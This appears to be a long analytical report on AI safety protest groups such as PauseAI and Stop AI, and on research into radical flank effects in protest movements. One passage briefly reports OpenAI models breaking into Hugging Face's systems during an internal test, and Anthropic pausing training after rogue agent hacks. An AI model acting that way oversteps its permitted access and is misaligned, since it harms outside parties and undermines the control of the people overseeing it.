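PauseAI marched again on 21 November. Even the higher crowd estimate, Mills's figure of around 1,000, is a small fraction of the September sign-ups.

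Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion held their own protest. They called it March Against the Machines, the same name as the joint march in February. Mills, writing for a little-known news site, reported that hundreds of people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He did not name PauseAI among the organisers.

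Pull The Plug's sign-up page, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, called for democratic oversight and regulation. Its listed concerns were misinformation, surveillance, data centres, stolen creative work and harms to women, trans people and racialised people. Marchers could join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. The page did not mention extinction or a pause. Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026) backed the protest for similar reasons, but also raised AI's "psycho-spiritual" effects and cited Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on protecting the human person.

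Neither Pull the Plug's page nor Mills explains why the February partners marched separately. They may have fallen out, or each may have wanted its own clear message. Separate marches kept their demands distinct, but two crowds of uncertain size a fortnight apart probably made less of an impression than one larger crowd would have.

### Where extinction risk appears

If alliances were causing mission drift, the texts that safety groups wrote with their partners should contain less and less about losing control of AI. The main texts of 2026 vary widely in how much they cover this.

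| Text | Main demand | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's page for the February march | Chief executives should support a conditional pause | Mentions "extreme risks" |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March | 33 principles, including a conditional ban on superintelligence | Loss of control in detail, extinction not at all |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition's statement of purpose | AI that is safe, democratized and fair | Neither |
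| Irreplaceable's page for the October walkout | An immediate freeze on AI | Both |
| Pull the Plug's page for the December march | Democratic oversight and regulation | Neither |

Whether a document uses the word "extinction" is a poor test by itself of whether it addresses that risk. The declaration never uses the word, but the first of its five sections, "Keeping Humans in Charge", calls for off-switches, independent oversight and a ban on systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. Anyone who wanted to prevent extinction would ask for much the same things. The declaration's condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence closely follows a statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, whose introduction did mention potential human extinction.

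Irreplaceable, founded by climate, civil rights and labour figures, was the most explicit about extinction. Its page quotes Hubinger, Coxon and others at length, and includes the line "The people building AI say it could kill us all" before turning to jobs, the climate and surveillance. So partners from other movements do not always push extinction out of a campaign. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the declaration came six months before the September warnings and the walkout a few weeks after them. But it cannot explain all of it, because Pull the Plug's call for December came later still and did not mention extinction.

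Preventing extinction was never Pull the Plug's mission, so its silence is weak evidence of mission drift. PauseAI kept its demand for a pause both in February, with a partner, and in November, when it led its own march. So far, the alliances have changed how safety groups explain their demands more than the demands themselves. The Pro-Human AI Coalition is the main exception, because a safety group co-founded it and its statement of purpose includes no demand for a pause or a ban.

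Safety groups could also drift from their original aims in how they spend their time and money, which joint statements do not show. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This could help families and give the institute influence with a Republican governor, but it does little to keep a highly capable AI system under control. One such project is compatible with the institute's original aim, but an outsider would need its budgets and staffing over several years to tell whether similar projects are replacing work on loss of control.

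## When radical activists help moderates and when they harm them

Leicht argues against a popular AI safety movement partly because protesters could discredit expert advocates. Others expect disruptive protests to make legislators more willing to meet with moderate campaigners. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect, which is a change that a movement's radicals cause in the support or success of its moderates.

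The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the phrase "radical flank" in *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975). She applied it to revolutionary women's groups and wrote that other feminists "could appear respectable" next to them. In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect and argued that it could help or harm moderates.

Whether a group counts as radical depends on which other groups it is compared with. Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) looked radical next to the NAACP, which fought segregation largely in the courts. By the late 1960s, advocates of Black Power had made the SCLC look moderate.

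### Tactics, demands and outcomes

A group can have radical demands without radical tactics. *Moderate vs. Radical NGOs* (Espinosa and Treich, 2020) compares animal charities that want better conditions on farms with abolitionist ones that want people to stop using animals altogether. Either kind can make its case in a leaflet. PauseAI and Stop AI both make far-reaching demands, but only Stop AI breaks the law to pursue them.

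Radical tactics also vary, from nonviolent disruption like sitting down in a road to violence like injuring a security guard. Property damage, such as the suffragettes' window-breaking, is harder to classify, and some researchers count it as violence.

There are also several ways to judge whether a protest worked. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) distinguishes harm to public opinion from harm to public policy, and harm to the movement's demand from harm to the movement itself. Just Stop Oil was a small British group that blocked roads and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. The public disliked the group but did not turn against its cause. In a 2023 survey, only 16% viewed it favourably, but 82% agreed that climate change was an important issue.

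Researchers who study radical flanks also measure support for moderate groups and how much money those groups raise. A protest can improve one outcome and worsen another, so a study of donations cannot show how the protest affected votes.

### How radicals could help or harm

The best-studied mechanism is contrast. Suppose a woman reads that climate activists have thrown stones at oil workers' cars. A group that lobbies and holds rallies now seems less extreme to her. She identifies more easily with its members, so she becomes more willing to support them.

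The same news story can also cause guilt by association. If the woman thinks of both groups simply as "climate activists", her anger at the stone-throwers spreads to the lobbyists. Opponents have a reason to encourage this confusion. In 2023 Grant Shapps, then Britain's energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

Disruption also attracts attention, which can force politicians to take a position. Extinction Rebellion's London march in April 2023 was at least a hundred times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil got more press coverage that month. The number of British articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues think the two were probably connected, although the two main parties were also arguing about licences at the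 time.

The attention often went to the activists instead of their demand. Only about 14% of articles about Just Stop Oil mentioned licences, and in a small survey 17 of 250 people could describe the demand accurately. Reporters also quoted the activists less over time. The tone of coverage may matter too. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) links media framing and activists' tactics to how people judge climate activism, and links those judgements to whether people will bear a cost to support climate action.

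Bargaining pressure can work even if the public never changes its mind. Radicals make trouble for a company or government, which wants the trouble to end but does not want to reward the people causing it, so it offers concessions to moderates instead. When Rainforest Action Network threatened the retailer Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples asked the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help. The political scientist Devashree Gupta has modelled this as a game in which moderates decide whether to distance themselves from radicals and the authorities then decide whether to make concessions. In her model, strong authorities that refuse to concede can repress the whole movement.

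Radicals can also drive participants away from a movement. Violence makes a demonstration more dangerous, so parents with young children and people who could lose their jobs stay at home. Smaller crowds give the movement less influence.

Finally, governments can use radicals to justify repression, and new police powers may apply to moderates too. Britain's Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil in defence of stricter protest laws, which the police then used mainly against that group. Most people (63%) already supported proposals to criminalise tactics such as blocking roads before the group became known, but it may have made harsh penalties easier to defend. In 2023 only 29% of people favoured prison for disruptive but nonviolent protest in general, while in a 2024 survey a majority welcomed the long sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists.

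### Money and votes in the civil rights era

Haines's study, which Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites in defence of Just Stop Oil, bases its argument on the outside income of seven major American civil rights organisations from the 1950s to 1970. As radical Black groups became more active, white donors gave more to moderate ones, and foundations, corporations and the federal government became increasingly important sources of money. Haines concluded that part of the country's elite wanted to calm the cities and found the moderates' demands manageable. The radicals therefore seem to have helped the moderates more by putting pressure on the elite to bargain than by making the moderates look reasonable in comparison.

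Nearly half of Haines's income data were missing or estimated, partly because King's organisation and the Congress of Racial Equality would not release complete records. The figures for moderate groups such as the NAACP, which matter most to his argument, were more complete. Estimating what donors would have given without the radicals is a harder problem. Televised attacks on peaceful marchers, for example, could have increased donations whether or not anyone had called for Black Power. Moderates' success could also have contributed to radicalism, since radicals may escalate when moderates start to attract most of the attention and money.

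In a 2020 study of Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Peaceful protests did most to put civil rights on the agenda when police or white mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, news coverage and politicians' speeches shifted towards "social control".

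Places where riots broke out differed from other places in many ways, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the riots' effect on voting. Riots followed King's assassination in April 1968, but rain kept people indoors in some places. If rain in April affected the vote in November only by preventing riots, it worked rather like a random experiment. Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and probably tipped the election to Richard Nixon. The range is wide, and the estimate fails if voters in rainy areas were already shifting differently for some other reason.

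Haines and Wasow can both be right, because donors and voters may react differently to the same riot. A foundation might give more money to a moderate Black organisation while a frightened white voter switches to Nixon. A few hundred donors can transform an organisation's budget, but an election depends on millions of people who may never have heard of the organisation. Wasow's results also count against treating all disruption as harmful, because he classed sit-ins as nonviolent, though they were disruptive and often illegal.

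### Armed flanks and the size of the crowd

In 2015, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined the most extreme kind of radical flank, an armed struggle for the same cause. They compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, some of which took place alongside such a struggle. All the campaigns had very ambitious aims, such as bringing down a government or ending an occupation.

Chenoweth and Schock found that having an armed flank did not directly make campaigns more likely to succeed. Campaigns with armed flanks tended to have fewer participants, and smaller campaigns succeeded less often, which suggests an indirect harm. In case studies, they judged that violent flanks had damaged the 1988 uprising in Burma and the struggle against apartheid between 1952 and 1961. They found both benefits and harms in the Philippines in the 1980s and in the later, successful campaign against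 apartheid. They concluded that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite violent flanks, which are seldom the reason for their success.

Frustration with a small campaign might also lead its members to take up arms, in which case low participation would be a cause of the armed flank rather than a result. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) cites two other quantitative studies that found positive effects. Those studies measured a campaign's progress, which can include partial concessions, so a violent flank could help win a concession without improving the chance of final victory. In any case, evidence from civil wars is a poor guide to the effects of protests such as motorway blockades.

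### Experiments on contrast

Experiments can separate tactics from demands, which usually go together in real movements. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two such experiments with American participants. Each person first read about an activist group whose tactics and demands were varied independently. They then read about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone.

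In the first experiment, with 1,116 people, the groups campaigned for animals. The first group wanted either kinder farming or an end to all use of animals. It either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and poured animal blood on delivery trucks, with some members advocating violence against farmers. In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about climate groups. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched or damaged property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

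The moderate group did better when the other group used radical tactics. In the animal experiment, average support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale. In the climate experiment, it rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to act for them rose from 48.9 to 53.1. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Participants judged the moderates' tactics less extreme after reading about the radicals, as the contrast mechanism predicts. The radicals lost support, but the researchers found no loss for broader animal or climate causes.

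These gains are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design made the two groups easier to contrast, because participants read about one soon after the other. Someone who hears about the radicals three weeks before the moderates may remember only that activists threw stones. The experiments also didn't include politicians or newspapers telling participants that the two groups were really one.

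Dasch and colleagues found a larger effect among 485 people in Britain, who read an invented news article about two groups that opposed a university's decision to offer less sustainable food. In one version, both groups were peaceful. In another, the text about the first group stayed the same, but the second group harassed people who would not sign its petition and injured a security guard. In a third, both groups were violent.

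Support for the peaceful group averaged 3.36 out of 7 when it was paired with another peaceful group and 4.12 when it was paired with a violent one, a gain of half a standard deviation. But nearly all the participants already sympathised with environmental concerns. In a second experiment, with 455 Americans and a campaign against fracking, support for the moderates rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sympathisers rated their support for the moderates about half a point higher when the other group was violent, while unsympathetic participants did not. A direct test of whether the effect differed between the two kinds of participant was inconclusive, though.

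The British result also did not replicate in an early attempt. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, used the same story with 127 Americans and found practically no difference in support (0.03 standard deviations). By a rough calculation, the plausible range is about −0.3 to 0.4. That excludes the original study's gain of 0.5, at least for people like Kane's participants, but includes the smaller gain that Simpson and colleagues found.

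*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* poses a more serious problem. It describes a much larger, preregistered French experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a public transport blockade or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses were larger when the action was more extreme. Support for a moderate climate group did not increase. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each condition had about 1,600 people, enough to detect a gain as large as the one in Simpson and colleagues' experiments.

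What moderates say about radicals may explain some of the disagreement. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, found that a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. The moderates gained no support when they endorsed the actions. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, the moderates gained support without saying anything about the radicals, so public criticism may not always be necessary. Endorsement looks like the riskier choice, since it leads people to see the two groups as belonging together.

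### Just Stop Oil and the M25

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopping traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and commissioned a YouGov survey before the protests began. YouGov questioned 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. The study later appeared in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). Brent Simpson also led the 2022 experiments, so this study is not fully independent of them.

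Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% over two weeks. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to show larger increases in support for Friends of the Earth and identification with it. This link is better evidence of a radical flank effect than the overall rise, because many other things could have changed opinion during that time.

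One of them was COP27, a United Nations climate summit that ran from 6 to 18 November. Social Change Lab thinks the summit explains why support for climate policies rose between the surveys. But it argues that the summit cannot easily explain the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth, since people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. Still, someone who followed the news closely that fortnight could have learned more about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth for separate reasons. Asking about both groups in the same survey may also have sharpened the contrast between them.

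There were hints of polarisation. People who did not identify with Friends of the Earth tended to become less supportive of climate policies as they learned more about Just Stop Oil, while people who did identify with it became more supportive. The pattern was clear in overall levels of awareness and support, but not in how they changed during the campaign.

*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a newer British experiment that used real news stories instead of invented groups. Vandeweerdt and a collaborator gathered mainstream articles about disruptive environmental protests over the two years to October 2025. They drew 100 at random, giving more weight to articles that more people were likely to have read, and showed each one to about 26 people. They then compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing.

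| Measure | Without an article | Change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment among Britain's top problems | 13% | +13% |
| Supported three environmental policies on average | 47% | +3% |
| Agreed "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | −5% |

The changes are presumably in percentage points, because smaller ones would be hard to detect with a control group of that size. Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change.

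The fall in environmentalist identity could matter, because people who see themselves as environmentalists are more likely to act for the environment. Readers whose identification as environmentalists fell more also showed a smaller increase in policy support. Vandeweerdt and a collaborator suspect that many readers who identified less as environmentalists only meant that they were unlike the protesters in the article, and they lean towards thinking the activism did more good than harm. Of the twelve colleagues they asked, six considered the gain in policy support more important, one chose the loss of identity, and five could not decide.

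The results are preliminary and cover only how a single article affects an individual reader. They do not cover television or social media, where people may see an angry driver dragging a protester off the road before they read any explanation. The experiment also did not measure support for moderate groups, so it is evidence about support for the cause, not about the radical flank effect in the strict sense.

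### What happens after the first month

Most experiments measure opinions within minutes, but people hear about protests for years. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It tracks the reputation of Fridays for Future, a moderate German group that mostly organised authorised marches, alongside the radical group Last Generation, which blocked traffic. The researchers used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets, four on the left and four on the right.

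Opinion of Fridays for Future changed for many reasons, so the researchers compared the effects of news about the radical group, Last Generation, and news about the more moderate Fridays for Future. For every ten additional articles in the previous 30 days, the odds that a news article was more favourable to the moderates were 20% higher if the coverage was about the radicals rather than the moderates. The difference arose mainly because repeated coverage of the moderates made later articles less favourable, perhaps through fatigue. Coverage of the radicals did little to improve the moderates' image directly.

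Ten additional articles about Last Generation raised the odds of a more favourable reader comment about Fridays for Future by 7% on left-leaning sites and lowered them by 5% on right-leaning ones.

The benefits did not last, and Last Generation's arrival did not reliably improve the moderates' standing. On left-leaning sites, the odds of a more favourable comment rose by 14% for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future but by 7% for every 100 about Last Generation. Comments come from unusually engaged readers, and a few outlets supplied most of them, so they are poor evidence about the general public. They still suggest that a tactic can lose its value with repetition. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* advises activists to check whether a tactic has begun to provoke mainly negative reactions, and cites Last Generation's relaunch as New Generation as one way to change course.

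### Why the findings conflict

Part of the conflict disappears once the outcomes are separated, as the table shows.

| Study | Method | Moderate groups | The wider cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haines | Income records | More funding | Not measured |
| Wasow | Votes and news coverage | Not measured | Harm from violence, gain from nonviolence |
| Simpson and colleagues | Experiments with invented groups | Small gain | No change |
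| Dasch and colleagues | Experiments with invented groups | Gain in one of two | No change in the one that asked about the overall movement |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Experiment in France | No gain | Loss |
| Social Change Lab | Survey around a real protest | Small gain | No clear link |
| Vandeweerdt | Experiment with real articles | Not measured | More policy support, weaker identity |
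| Mayrhofer and colleagues | News articles and comments | Brief gain or loss, depending on the audience | Not measured |

Most of the evidence that radicals help is about moderate organisations, while much of the evidence that they harm is about the cause, elections or the radicals themselves. An earlier American paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, found in three experiments that extreme tactics lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. This finding is compatible with a small gain for moderates, because a person can like a cause slightly less and still prefer its most moderate representatives.

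Differences in what the studies measured cannot fully explain their conflicting results. The French researchers measured support for a moderate group, as Simpson and colleagues did, but got a different finding from a similar kind of experiment. Researchers also disagree about whether radical protest reduces support for the cause itself. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies in which people turned against disruptive activists but not against the climate movement or climate action. Those studies had 178 and 511 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest loss of support like the one found among 8,001 people in France.

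Research methods probably explain some of the remaining differences between findings. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that studies finding harm to activists or their policies have mostly been laboratory experiments with invented groups, while studies of real groups more often find neutral or positive effects. People may be mostly annoyed by an unfamiliar group at first, and less so as it becomes familiar. But real groups campaign amid summits, elections and other news, and researchers can mistake the effects of those events for the effects of protest.

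Audience matters too, but not consistently. The German comments split between left and right, but party affiliation made no difference in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. One study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests linked a mix of violent and nonviolent protest nearby with more support for the protesters' policy goals among conservatives. Wasow found the opposite pattern in white voting in 1968. The protests were half a century apart and the studies measured support differently, so neither study gives a general rule about conservative audiences.

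### How many people must tell the groups apart?

A simple model shows why contrast and guilt by association can make the same protest help one moderate group and harm another. Suppose a share *d* of the public sees the radicals and moderates as distinct. Among these people, the moderates gain *c* percentage points of support through contrast. Among everyone else, they lose *t* points because the radicals' bad reputation spreads to them. The average change in support is:

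*dc* − (1 − *d*)*t*

Moderates gain overall when this is above zero, which means that *dc* must exceed *t* − *dt*. Moving the terms with *d* to one side gives *d*(*c* + *t*) > *t*, so the condition is:

*d* > *t* / (*c* + *t*)

With invented values of 2 points for *c* and 6 for *t*, the threshold is 6/8, or 75%. If 90% of people can tell the groups apart, moderates gain 1.2 points overall. If only 60% can, moderates lose 1.2 points. Moderates can therefore lose overall even when most people can tell the groups apart. If the loss were 2 points, the same as the gain, the threshold would fall to 50%.

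The model also suggests why experimental results may be too optimistic. Researchers push *d* close to 100% when they introduce two named groups and test whether participants understood the descriptions. Outside the laboratory, many people know only that some activists blocked a road.

Moderates can raise *d* by using a clearly different name, spokesperson and tactics, and by criticising actions they reject. Opponents can lower it by describing everyone as part of one network. An injury could also increase *t* overnight, and criticism that sounds insincere might reduce *c*.

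The model leaves out attention to the issue, bargaining pressure, donations, lost participants and repression. It also treats all opinions as equally important. A moderate group could lose 1 point of public support and still benefit if a frightened company offered it a good agreement. It could also gain 1 point and end up worse off if it lost the only legislator willing to sponsor its bill. The gains and losses may also differ in how long they last. In Germany the moderates' advantage appeared in coverage over a month and faded over longer periods, whereas a new law against protest can remain in force for decades.

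## Radical and moderate groups in AI safety

Outsiders easily confuse the groups that campaign on AI risk. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and the founders of Stop AI came from PauseAI. The groups are easier to tell apart when ranked separately by how much they demand and by what they will do to get it.

| Group | Main demand | Usual tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Transparency, incident reporting and similar rules | Lobbying |
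| MIRI | An international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI | Books and briefings |
| PauseAI | A pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty | Letters to legislators and lawful protests |
| Stop AI | A permanent international ban on developing AI | Protests, some of which break the law |

Stop AI is the most radical of the four on both scales. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the group's members think AI development will probably lead to human extinction. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical tactics changed how people saw moderates, but radical demands did not. If the same holds for AI, Encode has more to gain or lose from Stop AI's blockades than from PauseAI's call for a treaty.

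Legality is only a rough measure of how extreme a tactic is. A hunger strike breaks no law and endangers only the striker, but many people would find it more alarming than a sit-in that ends with a fine. Groups with moderate tactics can also be hostile to the rest of the community. ControlAI holds no demonstrations, but Transformer found that the group's published strategy includes over 500 words criticising Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder.

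### PauseAI and Moyer's four roles

PauseAI denies that it is the radical flank. Da Rui and Fournes base this on the work of Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, who argued in 2001 that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at once. It tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes apply the roles to AI safety as follows:

- **Citizens** understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. This role includes science communicators and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.
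- **Reformers** work inside institutions by briefing politicians and drafting policy, as ControlAI and MIRI do.
- **Change Agents** organise citizens and win over the majority. PauseAI claims this role.
- **Rebels** force an issue onto the public agenda from the margins, through opposition and defiance. Da Rui and Fournes assign this role to groups that build on general anti-AI feeling.

They expect most readers to take PauseAI for a Rebel because it holds protests. They reply that PauseAI protests to show how large and serious its constituency is, and keeps its protests "solution-oriented and mainstream-coded". They argue that if PauseAI looked like a Rebel, it would lose credibility and make ordinary people more reluctant to voice concern about AI. They accept that radical activists can widen the range of opinions the public will consider, but they refuse to ally with anyone they expect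 to foster violence.

Moyer's roles describe what a group is trying to do, whereas a radical flank effect depends on what other people think it is doing. A legislative aide who sees PauseAI's placards on the news probably doesn't know Moyer's term "Change Agent". Whether PauseAI counts as radical or moderate also depends on the group it is compared with. It makes a radical demand compared with Encode, so it could make Encode look reasonable, but it is law-abiding compared with Stop AI and might gain from that contrast. Da Rui and Fournes call Moyer's scheme a rule of thumb for practitioners, not a law.

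### When company leaders ask to slow down

A demand can become less radical even if its wording stays the same. In 2023, calling for a pause meant openly disagreeing with the leading AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents.

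More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

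A call for a pause therefore no longer marks someone as unusually worried about AI. It is a better indication of whom they trust to act on that worry. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose when to pause and when to resume. The letter called for the ability to slow down, while PauseAI wants a treaty that would bind every company and country. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the companies' pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Stop AI has gained less from the change because hardly anyone at the companies wants a permanent ban.

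PauseAI's demand for a pause could sound fairly ordinary to an OpenAI researcher, but it is still radical in parts of Washington. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that September, "because the Chinese won't pause." But in August, Senator Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg that their companies were losing control of their technology, and within a month he co-sponsored the bill for a temporary pause.

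Support from company leaders also creates problems. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* describes three objections to the letter: China would not wait, some signers could simply stop their own companies, and large companies often use safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If companies adopt the language of a pause while opposing binding rules, campaigners will have to explain why the companies' version is not enough.

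Nolan links the training pauses to the rogue AI agents, and some people in the industry credited the employees' letter with the change. Neither explanation involves radical tactics such as blockades or hunger strikes.

### Stop AI from its founding to the OpenAI lockdown

Stop AI grew out of a "No AGI" (artificial general intelligence) hashtag on social media. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since the group began, though Kirchner helped organise a PauseAI protest in 2024.

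On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of them. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*, police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, and they refused. Police arrested three of them, including Reichstadter.

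Stop AI targeted AI safety organisations as well as companies. That same month, a protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. In April, another protester shouted at an event with Bengio, who has spent years warning about AI. Émile Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL critique, was one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters. To people who follow the field closely, Stop AI therefore looks more like an opponent of AI safety than its radical wing.

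In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with a recently hired staff member over radical language he had used before joining. The Center wanted to reach ordinary people and had hired John Sherman, a podcast host with a following among them, as director of public engagement. Transformer reports that they parted after it emerged that Sherman had said the "proper reaction" to AI risk was to burn down AI labs. Sherman started a new organisation on extinction risk that November.

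In September 2025, three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Reichstadter held his strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi held his for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. The strikes brought press attention to a handful of people, but neither company stopped developing AI. A hunger strike disrupts nobody's work, so a company can wait for it to end unless the public sides with the striker.

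Stop AI then made headlines twice in November. Early in the month, someone from San Francisco's public defender's office walked on stage at a public event and served Altman with a subpoena to appear at the trial of Stop AI protesters. Later that month, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing when Goldman wrote about the group the following April.

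By then Stop AI had removed both of its founders. In December, KQED reported that Reichstadter was back in jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate alight but injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. In *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman’s home*, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report that he was carrying a document that threatened Altman and discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

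Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges, and no jury has yet heard either case. In May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Newsday. The federal charges are possession of an unregistered firearm and attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives, Courthouse News reports. On 8 July, a judge set his preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said he was in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack.

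Police had also searched for a possible accomplice, an unidentified woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but accounts that treat him as a lone attacker were written before the search became public.

He had been in contact with both protest groups. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, or roughly one every three weeks. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. In a December 2025 post quoted by Goldman, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI says he joined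 its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and posted nothing more after members told him it would.

PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped once colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI disclosed this itself, which was wise, because anyone who discovered the deletions later could have taken them for a cover-up.

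Stop AI's older protests came to court that summer. A jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old organiser, over the February 2025 blockade, and in June a judge sentenced her to two weeks in jail. She was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. About twenty people came to the group's press conference outside City Hall, where Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that it was turning its attention from company executives to the city's legislators. Stop AI was therefore moving towards the targets moderates choose, though it had not softened its demand.

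### Blame and replies

Within days, several people with ties to the industry or the government blamed those who warn about extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the conversation about AI was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences". Angelo's *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (2026) reports that he criticised two extremes: people who promised a life of leisure for everybody, and "doomers", who had a very dark view of humanity. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that doomers should look at "what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticised "incendiary rhetoric" without naming a side, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

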